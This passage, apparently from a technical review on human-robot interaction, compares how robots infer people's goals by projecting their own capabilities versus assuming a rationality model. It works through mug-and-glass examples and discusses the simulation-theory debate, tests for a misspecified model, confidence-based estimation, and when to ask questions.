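In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must depart from that model in ways that reduce the robot's accuracy. One departure is that teachers vary, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them. A mixture of the two models fitted them far better than either alone, but a robot that used the mixture inferred the reward no more accurately. Simulating this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which was not enough to make it less accurate than the literal robot, so Milli and Dragan suspect other departures that they have not identified.

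They add a small example to prove that better prediction can go with worse inference. A robot has nine observations of people with goal A or goal B, and gives the two goals equal priors:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
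| Second model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine actions four times as probable as the second does. Only action 2 leaves any doubt about the goal. The first model treats it as a toss-up, so the probability it gives to the correct goals in all nine cases is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second gives goal B a probability of 2/3, which is the better bet, and scores (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The published proof has (2/3)³ in the last step, which would reverse the result, but only two of the observations call for that factor.)

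The second model does better because its error offsets an error in the priors, which are equal even though six of the nine observations come from people with goal B. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128. A designer who improves the model of how people choose may therefore also have to correct the priors before the inferences improve. Correcting the priors might not have helped the pedagogic robot, though. Its model fitted the teachers better than the literal one did but was still wrong about them, and some errors in a model can lead a robot to favour the wrong reward function whatever the priors.

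## Comparing the two kinds of error on the same behaviour

A robot that treats a woman as a copy of itself and a robot that assumes the wrong β both apply Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihood, so we can give them the same observation and compare what they infer.

### What each method puts into the formula

Both methods use the formula introduced at the start and differ only in the likelihood. Self-as-simulator reasoning takes the likelihood from the robot's own policy, while IRL takes it from a rule the designer chose, such as the Boltzmann formula.

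The IRL framework that Skalse and Abate use is general enough to cover both. It needs only some model of how a reward function turns into behaviour. The model doesn't have to be a simple formula, so it could be the robot's own planner.

The framework requires that the robot never sees behaviour its model rules out, and a self-model can easily break this condition. The Boltzmann formula gives every action in the choice set a nonzero probability. But a robot's own policy may give zero probability to something the robot never does, such as opening a box with an elbow. If the robot then sees a person do this, none of the goals it considers can explain the action.

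In practice the two methods overlap. Besides β, the Boltzmann formula needs a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, and an estimate of what each action does and how much effort it takes. Designers often take some of these from the robot, as with the choice set in the spilled-coffee example, so the system contains a partial self-model.

### The stiff shoulder again

The woman in the earlier example can take a mug from a high shelf or a glass from the counter. Her stiff shoulder lowers the value of the mug by 4, and she chooses with β = 1. The table shows the probability that she prefers the mug, first after she takes the glass once, and then after ten days on which she takes the glass nine times and the mug once. Someone with the same stiff shoulder who prefers the mug would take the glass on 88 per cent of days, so taking it nine times in ten is typical of such a person.

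| What the robot assumes | One glass | Nine glasses, one mug |
|---|---|---|
| Her effort, β = 1 (correct) | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Her effort, β = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Her effort, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.99999 |
| The robot's effort (none), β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.0000001 |

After one glass, a β that is ten times too low or three times too high makes almost no difference, while using the robot's own effort makes a large one. To see why, let d be the value of the glass to her minus the value of the mug. The Boltzmann formula then gives:

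P(takes the glass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

With her true effort, d is 2 if she prefers the mug and 6 if she prefers the glass. For any positive β, the larger d gives the higher probability. So in a single choice between two options, β can change how strongly the robot favours a hypothesis, but not which one it favours.

The robot's own effort lowers both values of d by 4, to −2 and 2. The order again stays the same, so a preference for the glass is still the better explanation. But the two hypotheses now make very different predictions, and the robot treats weak evidence as strong.

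Projection is sometimes the smaller error. On a day when she takes the mug, the correct probability that she prefers it is 0.98. Using the robot's own effort gives 0.88, while using β = 0.1 gives 0.56.

Over many choices, a wrong β can also lead the robot to infer the wrong preference, because it compares how often she takes the glass with how often it would expect her to under each preference. With β = 0.1, it expects her to take the glass 55 per cent of the time if she prefers the mug and 65 per cent if she prefers the glass. If she prefers the mug, she actually takes the glass 88 per cent of the time, which is closer to 65, so the robot concludes that she prefers the glass.

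A β of 3 causes the opposite mistake. A woman with the same shoulder who prefers the glass takes the mug about once in 400 days. The robot assigns this such a low probability that a single choice of the mug outweighs 13 years of choosing the glass, and it eventually infers that she prefers the mug.

Neither the assumed β nor the assumed effort has to be exact. With her true effort, any β between about 0.54 and 1.96 leads to the right answer in the long run, whichever she prefers. With the right β, the assumed effort can be anywhere between about 2.5 and 6.6. The robot's own effort is zero, well outside this range. Adjusting β cannot compensate, because if she prefers the mug, the log odds in favour of the mug change by an average of −1.52β a day, which is negative for every positive β.

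How much this matters depends on what the robot is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish IRL used to imitate someone from IRL used to understand what they want. A robot that only imitates the woman will take the glass, as she does, whichever error it makes, but a robot meant to save her the reach has to infer that she would rather have the mug.

### How the errors differ for a designer

| | Self-as-simulator reasoning | IRL with an assumed rule |
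|---|---|---|
| Source of error | The person differs from the robot | The person differs from the designer's rule |
| Direction | Towards the goal the robot would have had if it had acted as she did | Depends on the rule; a wrong β often only misjudges the strength of the evidence, while a missed bias can reverse it |
| Shared cause | One trait of the robot can distort effort, options and view together | One wrong β affects every choice, but separate faults need not point the same way |
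| After an upgrade to the robot | Its interpretation of people changes too | No change, unless the system borrows the robot's actions or effort |
| Human data needed | None to start | None with a fixed β and a short list of goals; demonstrations to learn a detailed reward |
| Found by inspecting the robot? | Partly: the robot's traits are measurable, but the person's are not in it | Rarely: β is easy to read, but the robot offers no clue to whether it is right |

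A shared cause matters because the robot may count the same mistake several times. Suppose the woman keeps an old set of crockery on the high shelf and a new set on the counter, and at dinner she takes a glass, a plate and a bowl from the counter. If the values and effort for each item are the same as before, the correct probability that she prefers the old set is 0.41. A robot that uses its own effort in place of hers gives 0.0025, because it makes the same mistake about all three items. An IRL system that uses her true effort and a separate β for each item might set two of the βs too low, at 0.1, and one too high, at 3. These errors partly cancel, and the system gives 0.42. With β = 0.1 for all three items, it gives 0.38.

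Upgrading a robot's hardware can cause errors that are hard to trace, because nobody has changed the software that interprets people. Suppose the robot's arm is worn, so that reaching the high shelf takes the same effort, 4, for the robot as for the woman. Its self-model is then right about her, and it gives the mug a probability of 0.47 when she takes the glass. After a technician fits a new motor, the robot's effort falls to zero, and it gives the mug only 0.12 the next time she takes the glass. For a woman with healthy shoulders, the same repair corrects an error, since 0.12 is the right answer for her.

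Raileanu and colleagues' SOM agents have the same property by design, because any training that changes how an agent plays also changes how it interprets its partner.

An engineer can find some of these problems by inspecting the robot before anyone uses it. If the robot assigns no effort to the high shelf, the engineer can guess that this will be wrong for many older people, though not by how much. If the robot's policy is a neural network, there may be no effort setting to read, and the engineer would have to run the policy and see what it chooses.

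### The case for projecting

A self-model's main attraction is that it supplies a detailed policy before the robot has watched anyone. A household robot already knows that someone who wants cookies from a locked box has to unlock it first. A designer using IRL would have to provide that knowledge separately or let the robot learn it.

Raileanu and colleagues make a similar argument for SOM. Their agents do not need to collect the other player's moves in advance, estimate a reward function from them and then train another policy on that reward. In the coin and recipe games, when agents correctly identified the other player's goal, they did so within the first five steps 80 per cent of the time. SOM also needed no extra parameters to model the other player, though it took longer to train than the baselines. However, the players were very alike, which is the condition most favourable to a self-model.

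Psychologists have found something similar in people. Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, describe a study in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60 per cent of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused thought only 27 per cent would. This tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices is called the false consensus effect.

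Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such a difference need not be a mistake, because a person's own choice is evidence about what people in general choose. Suppose a student considers every proportion of students willing to wear the sign equally likely. By Bayes' rule, she should expect 67 per cent to agree after learning of one student who agrees, and 33 per cent after learning of one who refuses. If that one student is herself, her estimate should be about 33 points higher if she agrees than if she refuses, which is also the gap in the study. Real students know other things about each other, so this doesn't show that their estimates were reasonable, but it does show that the gap alone is not evidence of bias. Stephen Hoch reported in 1987 that projection can improve people's predictions about others who resemble them, and that some people would have been more accurate if they had projected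 more.

A robot can benefit in the same way. Suppose it doesn't know whether the woman has a stiff shoulder, so it treats an effort of 0 and an effort of 4 as equally likely. When she takes the glass, it estimates a 0.35 probability that she prefers the mug. If her shoulders are healthy, the correct figure is 0.12, and the robot would have done better to project. If nine in ten of its users have healthy shoulders, it should give an effort of 0 a probability of 0.9, which lowers its estimate to 0.18.

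However, Dawes's argument only works if the predictor belongs to the group in question, as a student predicting other students does. A robot is not one of the people who use it, so it can't infer from its own effort how many of them have stiff shoulders. The nine in ten would have to come from data about people. A locked box is different because it won't open for the woman either.

### Saxe and Goldman on what errors show

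Researchers who study how people understand each other have long argued about whether a person's mistakes about others can reveal the method that person used. Of their two main theories, simulation theory resembles using a self-model, and theory-theory resembles using an assumed rule about how people behave.

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues that people's errors are evidence against simulation. She compares two ways of predicting where an inner tube will land after leaving a spiral waterslide. Someone who slides a miniature tube down a scale model will make errors on either side of the right answer. But many people who work it out in their heads draw a path that keeps curving after the tube leaves the slide, and almost nobody draws one that curves the other way. Errors that consistently go in one direction suggest that people are using a mistaken theory of motion.

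Saxe finds errors of this kind in how people think about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. The experimenter secretly moved a bead from the red and green dish into a bag, and the child knew that it was green but the adult didn't. When the experimenter asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, most children said red. A child who projected her own knowledge would have said green, and one who simulated the adult correctly would have said that the adult didn't know. Saxe concludes that the children were following the false rule that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it.

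Adults also make mistakes that don't look like projection. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. They claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good and less of the bad. In other situations, people expect others to be more rational than they are.

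Saxe accepts that simulation can explain the curse of knowledge, because a simulator who fails to set aside what she knows will feed the wrong beliefs into her simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) attributes to Alvin Goldman the view that simulation predicts egocentric errors. Keeping their own beliefs and preferences out of the process takes effort, so simulators will often attribute to someone else the state they would be in themselves. In a note responding to Saxe in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, Goldman (2008) adds that many errors fit a form of simulation based on imagination rather than on an automatic response to someone's movements or expressions.

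In another note, Goldman discusses an example from Frédérique de Vignemont that is close to the reverse of the stiff shoulder case. Someone with a bad back sees another person carrying a heavy box and assumes that the other person is in pain. Goldman agrees that this is an egocentric error but doubts that it comes from an automatic response to the other person.

Goldman's prediction fits the errors that point towards the observer, but Saxe had already conceded many of those. The prediction doesn't explain why the children said red when they knew the bead was green. Short and Riggs attribute those answers to the children's limited processing capacity. They suggest that adults simulate others without simulating their biases, because the observer is calmer than the person in the situation. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were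 the strongest electric shocks available. Fourteen psychology students, who read a description of the experiment and had no authority figure putting pressure on them, predicted that between 0 and 3 per cent would do so.

This is a plausible account of Milgram's result, but it makes simulation theory harder to test. If an observer can leave out whichever bias would have produced the right answer, almost any error is compatible with simulation. The false consensus effect doesn't decide between simulation theory and theory-theory either. Short and Riggs think simulation explains it more simply, but they acknowledge that a theory-theorist could attribute it to a false rule that other people mostly share one's beliefs.

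Accuracy is no better a guide to whether a judgement came from simulation. Saxe reports that Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who first used errors to argue against simulation, later suggested that accurate judgements probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones do not. Saxe objects that a simplified theory also usually gives the right answer, or people wouldn't use it.

### What carries over to robots

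A designer usually knows which method a robot uses, so this dispute matters mainly when the method is hidden inside a trained network. Errors towards the robot's own traits are then only weak evidence of a self-model. In the ten days of glasses and mugs, a β of 0.1 led to the same conclusion as the robot's own effort, that the woman prefers the glass. Unlike psychologists, a designer can change the observer's body and repeat the test. If making the high shelf harder for the robot to reach changes what it infers about her, the robot is using itself as a model.

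Goldman expects egocentric errors because people find it hard to suppress their own point of view. That reason applies less well to robots, because a program that replaces an effort of 0 with an effort of 4 does so completely every time. A robot's egocentric errors are more likely to come from an adjustment its programmers left out, in which case it will misread the same woman in the same way every day.

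Confusion between self and other can also cause the opposite error, taking another person's beliefs for one's own. *Under Influence* (2016) argues that simulation should sometimes lead people to make this error, and uses this to question whether simulation could have evolved. A robot could make the same error because of the programming mistake described earlier, in which its list of objects and the woman's share one record. If the program writes her false belief into that record, the robot will also think that the cookies are still in box A.

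The most useful part of the debate for a designer concerns similarity. Daniel Dennett objected that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagined would depend on what he knew about physics, so he would really be using a theory. Jane Heal and Goldman replied that this is true only when the two systems are very different. One person can simulate another without a theory because their minds work in similar ways. Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then at least assume this similarity, which is itself a piece of theory. One reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the simulator can rely on the similarity without assuming it, just as salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry.

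That reply defends simulation theory, but it offers little help to someone building a robot. A robot can interpret a person correctly without representing how the two are alike. But if it has no record of its assumptions, it can't check whether they hold for the next person.

Heal also limits simulation to reasoning. She thinks we can simulate how someone who wants sushi and knows a restaurant's number will decide to call, but we need facts about a drug to predict what it will do to their mind. A stiff shoulder is more like the drug. The robot can use its own planner to work out that someone who wants a drink will need a mug or a glass, but it needs information about this woman to know how much reaching the shelf hurts her.

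## Detecting a poor self-model and choosing a repair

A designer can often discover that a robot's self-model is wrong about someone before the robot starts helping her. The simplest way is to watch her do tasks whose goals the designer already knows and compare her actions with what the self-model predicts for those goals.

### Tests before use

The tall robot's self-model predicts that the woman will pull 20 per cent of the open boxes towards her when she is looking for cookies and 60 per cent when she is tidying. Suppose the designer asks her to look for cookies in a row of 20 boxes, and she pulls 12. Someone who pulled each box with probability 0.2 would pull that many about once in 10,000 attempts, so the self-model is wrong about her. In ordinary use the robot would have inferred that she was tidying, because 12 pulls is exactly the 60 per cent it predicts for that goal. If she then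 tidies another 20 boxes and pulls six, the designer can estimate the correct likelihood ratios of looking for cookies to tidying, which are 12 to 6 for a pull and 8 to 14 for a box left alone.

The tasks should cover every goal the robot might confuse with another. Reddy and colleagues needed several known tasks for a similar reason when they estimated what people believed about their controls. People may also behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them, as Milli and Dragan's teachers did. A designer can partly avoid this by recording ordinary activity and asking people afterwards what they were doing.

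A designer can also change one thing about a scene and check whether the robot's conclusion changes as it should. The designer can use recordings or a simulator for this, because the test is of the robot's reasoning, not the woman's behaviour. The table uses the earlier examples.

| Change | Correct response | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Move the mug from the high shelf to the counter; she still takes the glass | Probability that she prefers the mug falls from 0.47 to 0.12 | 0.12 both times: the robot is using its own effort |
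| Remove the barrier that hid the blue block from the teacher | Probability of "all" falls from 0.90 to 0.02 | 0.02 both times: no visibility filter. 0.90 both times: the robot always discards the block |
| Swap the snacks while she is out; she still opens box A | Probability that she wants cookies stays at 0.90 | Any fall: the robot's own knowledge is leaking |

The size of an error can also help. If the probability of cookies falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after the swap, the leak w is 0.25.

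Changing two things at once can hide a fault. Suppose the designer swaps the snacks and also lets the woman watch. The robot should then lower its probability that she wants cookies to 0.10, but even a robot that assumes everyone knows what it knows will do this.

With the woman's help, the same approach can measure what the self-model lacks. Suppose she chooses between the mug and the glass 20 times with both on the counter, and takes the mug 18 times. With the mug on the high shelf, she takes it 2 times out of 20. Her log odds of taking the mug fall from 2.2 to −2.2, so the shelf lowers the mug's value to her by about 4.4. The true figure was 4. With so few choices, the estimate could easily be off by 2 in either direction, but most of that range still leads to the right preference in the long run.

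### Checking the fit during use

Tests before use cannot cover everything people do at home, so the robot should also check how well its best explanation predicts their behaviour. Suppose the most probable goal should predict 90 per cent of the woman's moves, but only 12 of her last 20 match. If the self-model and the goal were both right, and the 20 moves were separate decisions, the chance of 12 or fewer matches would be about 0.0004.

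The robot picks the goal that best fits the moves after seeing them. If the right goal is on the list, the chosen goal matches at least as many moves as the right one. So if the self-model is also accurate, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.0004. A bad fit is therefore strong evidence that the right goal is missing from the list or the self-model is inaccurate.

A good fit is weaker evidence than a poor one, because a wrong goal can match a person's moves by luck, and the more goals the robot considers, the more likely this is. Suppose a robot watches a woman make 20 moves and raises an alarm if the best-fitting goal on its list matches 15 or fewer of them. With an accurate self-model, that would happen at most 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose her real goal isn't on the list, and each listed goal has a 50 per cent chance of matching any given move. If the list has one goal,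 the chance that it matches 16 or more moves, so that the robot raises no alarm, is 0.6 per cent. If the list has 30 goals whose matches are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 16 per cent.

Frequent checks require a stricter limit. If a robot examined 20 separate batches of moves, a limit of 15 could give it a better than even chance of at least one false alarm, while a limit of 12 would keep that chance below 1 per cent.

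No limit would expose the error about the stiff shoulder. The woman prefers the mug, but she takes the glass 88 per cent of the time because the mug is on a shelf that is hard for her to reach. A robot that assigns no effort to the reach expects the same 88 per cent from someone who prefers the glass. It therefore wrongly concludes that she prefers the glass, and its predictions will stay accurate for years. The robot needs evidence of her preference that doesn't depend on its model of her effort, such as her answer to a question or her choice when both the mug and the glass are on the counter.

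### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

A fit test gives an alarm or no alarm, but a robot can respond more gradually by treating the rationality parameter β as unknown and estimating it alongside the person's goal. If no goal explains the person's actions well, low values of β become more probable and the robot learns less from each action.

Suppose the woman can steer a robot arm in four directions. The mug is to the left and the glass to the right, and for each goal the correct direction has a value of 1 and the others 0. She steers up twice and then left, because she wants something the robot's model doesn't include. A robot that fixes β at 4 assigns a 98 per cent probability to the mug because of the single move left. A robot that starts by treating β = 0 and β = 4 as equally likely assigns a 99 per cent probability to β = 0 and leaves the mug at 50 per cent. If she steers left three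 times instead, this second robot assigns a 98 per cent probability to the mug, so it can still infer her goal when her moves fit its model.

At β = 0 every move is equally probable, so this hypothesis works like the "something else" goal described earlier. It has the same weakness, because the result depends on how many possible moves the designer counts.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to people teaching a robot arm. The robot considers many possible rewards, each a different weighting of features such as the cup's distance from a laptop. For each reward, it calculates the probability of each β. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every reward, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the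 reward, so Bobu and colleagues give all the weightings the same overall size to make their βs comparable.

Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward model included three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the model's features, the robot had low confidence in every reward.

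The method also failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that they cared about the laptop. The fit test missed this error because the wrong explanation fit those paths. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence because the other paths ignored the laptop.

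In the opposite case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot's model included. The best path by the robot's measure drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration looked too noisy to identify the reward, but all 12 together were enough. Low confidence can therefore mean that the robot's model includes the person's goal, but the designer defined it in an unnatural way.

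Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push the arm to correct it as it moves. This requires a faster estimate, which compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(|push|² − |smallest push|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much they mind the effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, someone who pushes with a force of 1.1 when 1 would have been enough gets a β of about 4.8. Someone who pushes with a force of 3 gets 0.125, which suggests they were trying to change something else. The robot learns less from a correction when this estimate is low.

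In a test of this method, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its final behaviour significantly closer to what people were trying to teach than fixing β did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. People also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding them. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

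*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the same signal to keep a small drone away from someone walking. The drone predicts that she will take a direct route to her goal. If she steps around spilled coffee that is missing from its model, its estimate of β falls and its predictions of where she will go spread out. It considers about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations, so its confidence can recover once she is past the spill. It then looks for an efficient route with no more than a 1 per cent chance of collision.

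In a simplified version with four possible steps, if the drone's model fixes β at 6, it gives a step in one particular wrong direction a 0.2 per cent chance, so the drone can fly there. If the model allows a 10 per cent chance that β is 0, the chance of that step rises to 2.7 per cent, and the drone has to stay away.

Fisac and colleagues report a significant improvement over a fixed β. Their method suits a drone, which can give people more room without knowing why they changed course. Low confidence alone is less useful to a household robot that has to fetch a mug or a glass.

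### Choosing a repair

If tests have located the fault, the designer can replace that part of the self-model and keep the rest. After the woman takes the glass once, the robot using the measured effort of 4.4 gives a probability of 0.48 that she prefers the mug, close to the correct 0.47. It still knows from its own experience that locked boxes need unlocking. This is the best repair when the fault is stable and easy to measure. It works less well when a shoulder is much stiffer in the morning, and the measurement may be wrong for the next person.

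If the designer knows how people vary but not which kind of person the robot is watching, the robot can average over several models of people. The earlier robot that gave a stiff shoulder a 50 per cent chance did this. Averaged over whether the woman's shoulder was stiff, the probability that she would take the glass was 0.50 if she preferred the mug and 0.94 if she preferred the glass. After she took the glass, the robot therefore gave a probability of 0.35 that she preferred the mug.

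The order of the averaging matters when the robot watches for several days. Suppose she takes the glass on nine of ten days. The robot should calculate the probability of all ten choices together for a person with a stiff shoulder, do the same for a person with healthy shoulders, and then average the two results. This gives the mug a probability of 0.48. If the robot averages separately for each day, as though her shoulder might change overnight, it gives the mug only 0.03.

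The 0.48 accurately reflects the robot's uncertainty, but it won't improve much with time, because a woman with a stiff shoulder who prefers the mug behaves exactly like a healthy one who prefers the glass. Averaging stops the robot from becoming falsely certain, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* also averages over several policies for each goal, and its basic formula weights them equally at every step. This could cause the same problem when a person sticks to one policy. In the paper's cooking task, a neural network trained on whole sequences of actions estimates the goals instead, which can avoid the problem.

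A designer who can't list the ways people differ might hope to learn a model of them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a guessed model can go wrong. A student who underestimates the work starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

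Their alternative is a neural network that takes a task description and a reward, and outputs a policy. They first train it on tasks whose rewards they know, so that it learns how the person plans. Then they hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in other tasks. This assumes the person plans the same way across similar tasks. In a second version, they don't know any rewards and assume the person is close to optimal.

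The experiments used simulated people in grid worlds, including some who gave in to temptation, some who misjudged risks and some who looked only a short way ahead. Learning how a person planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network used to learn this planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning, so a conventional planner with a slightly wrong model of people did better overall.

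Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases. They expected the method to improve with better neural planners, so it may work better now. It still makes sense to try a learned model only when there is plenty of data from known tasks, and to compare it with a simple correction.

The data must also come from the right people. In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) trained a neural network to group two-second stretches of wheelchair driving, using joystick commands and distance readings but no labels for what the drivers intended. This avoids having to list goals in advance. They kept one of three maps out of the training data to test whether the groups carried over to it.

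Zolotas and Demiris found that the groups corresponded to intended manoeuvres, but they identified these manoeuvres with an automatic rule instead of asking the drivers. All eight drivers were healthy, aged 25 to 33, and experienced with a robotic wheelchair. A model trained on them could misread someone with a tremor for the same reason a self-model would.

### When to ask

Asking is the most direct way to find out what the woman wants, but too many questions would make the robot a nuisance. Suppose she has taken the glass once, and the robot is about to put out a drink for her. The penalty is 10 for using the wrong cup and 2 for asking a question. If p is the robot's probability that its best guess is wrong, acting without asking has an expected penalty of 10p, so the robot should ask when p is above 0.2.

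A robot that uses its own effort assigns the mug a probability of 0.12. Its expected loss from acting is 1.2, so it puts out the glass. A robot that allows a 50 per cent chance of a stiff shoulder assigns the mug a probability of 0.35, which raises the expected loss from acting to 3.5, so it asks. If her shoulder is stiff, the correct probability is 0.47, and the first robot's expected loss was actually 4.7.

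The robot doesn't need a precise estimate of how common stiff shoulders are, because it will ask if the probability is above about 14 per cent. This assumes that she always answers correctly. If one answer in 20 were wrong, the expected loss from asking would be 2.5, and the robot should ask only if its chance of error was above 25 per cent.

Asking is also more useful when the answer applies for longer. If the answer settles which cup to use for the next ten days, and the robot would otherwise repeat its mistake every day, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.02. Even the robot that uses its own effort should then ask after the first day. But if it waits until she has taken the glass twice, it estimates its chance of error at 0.018 and no longer asks. A robot with an unreliable self-model should therefore ask early, before repeated observations make it too confident.

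The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Is the high shelf hard to reach?" would improve the robot's inferences about everything on the shelf, but if she says yes, the probability that she prefers the mug is still only 0.47. The robot could ask about her preference directly with "If I got the mug down for you, which would you rather have?"

Ying and colleagues' assistant, described earlier as deciding when to share facts, uses a similar test to decide when to ask for them. It compares its current plan with the plan it would make if it knew what the person knows about some fact, such as where an object is. At each step it picks the highest-scoring question or statement, or says nothing if none is worth the interruption.

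How much an answer changes the robot's plan doesn't show how much it helps, though. Suppose the robot is equally likely to fetch the cookies from either of two boxes, and an answer would make it 90 per cent likely to choose the right one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two plans is 0.37, whether the wrong box means a wasted second or a ruined dinner, so the designer has to choose a penalty for speaking that reflects what is at stake. The assistant's questions are also about the state of the world, while it infers the person's goal from their actions and messages, so it could be sure of the wrong goal and ask sensible questions about how to achieve it.

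There is less evidence about how much questions help in practice. Baek and colleagues' simulation found only a correlation between asking and success.

### Getting people to reveal their goals

A robot can sometimes learn a person's goal without asking, by arranging the situation so that the person's next action reveals it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* calls the most useful situations *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if a cook has gathered the ingredients common to a salad and a stew, the robot learns a lot from whether the cook puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

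The robot plans several steps ahead, alternating its own possible actions with the person's likely responses. It scores each sequence on how well it serves the task and on how much the next human action would reveal, takes the first action in the best one, then plans again. In the cooking task, it tends to do jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching water or a spoon, which leaves the more distinctive steps to the person.

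In simulations with 30 recipes, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps when nobody made a mistake. This method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for a method that chose actions to maximise the robot's information gain, 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without seeking out revealing situations, and 9.46 for a version that ignored the history of the interaction. The full method usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot using the same idea caught the other player sooner than two alternatives did.

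These results don't show what happens when the robot's models of people are wrong. The simulated people followed the same kind of policies the robot had been given, and the method assumes that people make no mistakes and don't change their goal. In the trials with real robots, one of the researchers played the human. The two cooking trials took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

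The idea can still help with a doubtful self-model if the robot creates a situation where the doubtful part doesn't matter. The robot can take the mug down from the high shelf and put it beside the glass. Her shoulder then has no effect on the choice, and 88 per cent of the time she will take the cup she prefers. The probability that she prefers the mug starts at 0.35, rises to 0.80 if she takes it and falls to 0.07 if she takes the glass. If she takes the mug again on a second day, the probability reaches 0.97.

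But the robot has to recognise that moving the mug would be informative. With the mug on the shelf, a robot that allows for a stiff shoulder expects her to take the glass with probability 0.50 if she prefers the mug and 0.94 if she prefers the glass. With both on the counter, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, so her choice would reveal much more about her preference. A robot that assumes reaching the shelf takes no effort predicts 0.12 and 0.88 in both cases, so it expects to learn nothing more by moving the mug. The designer therefore has to make the robot treat its self-model as uncertain before it will look for evidence that could correct that model.
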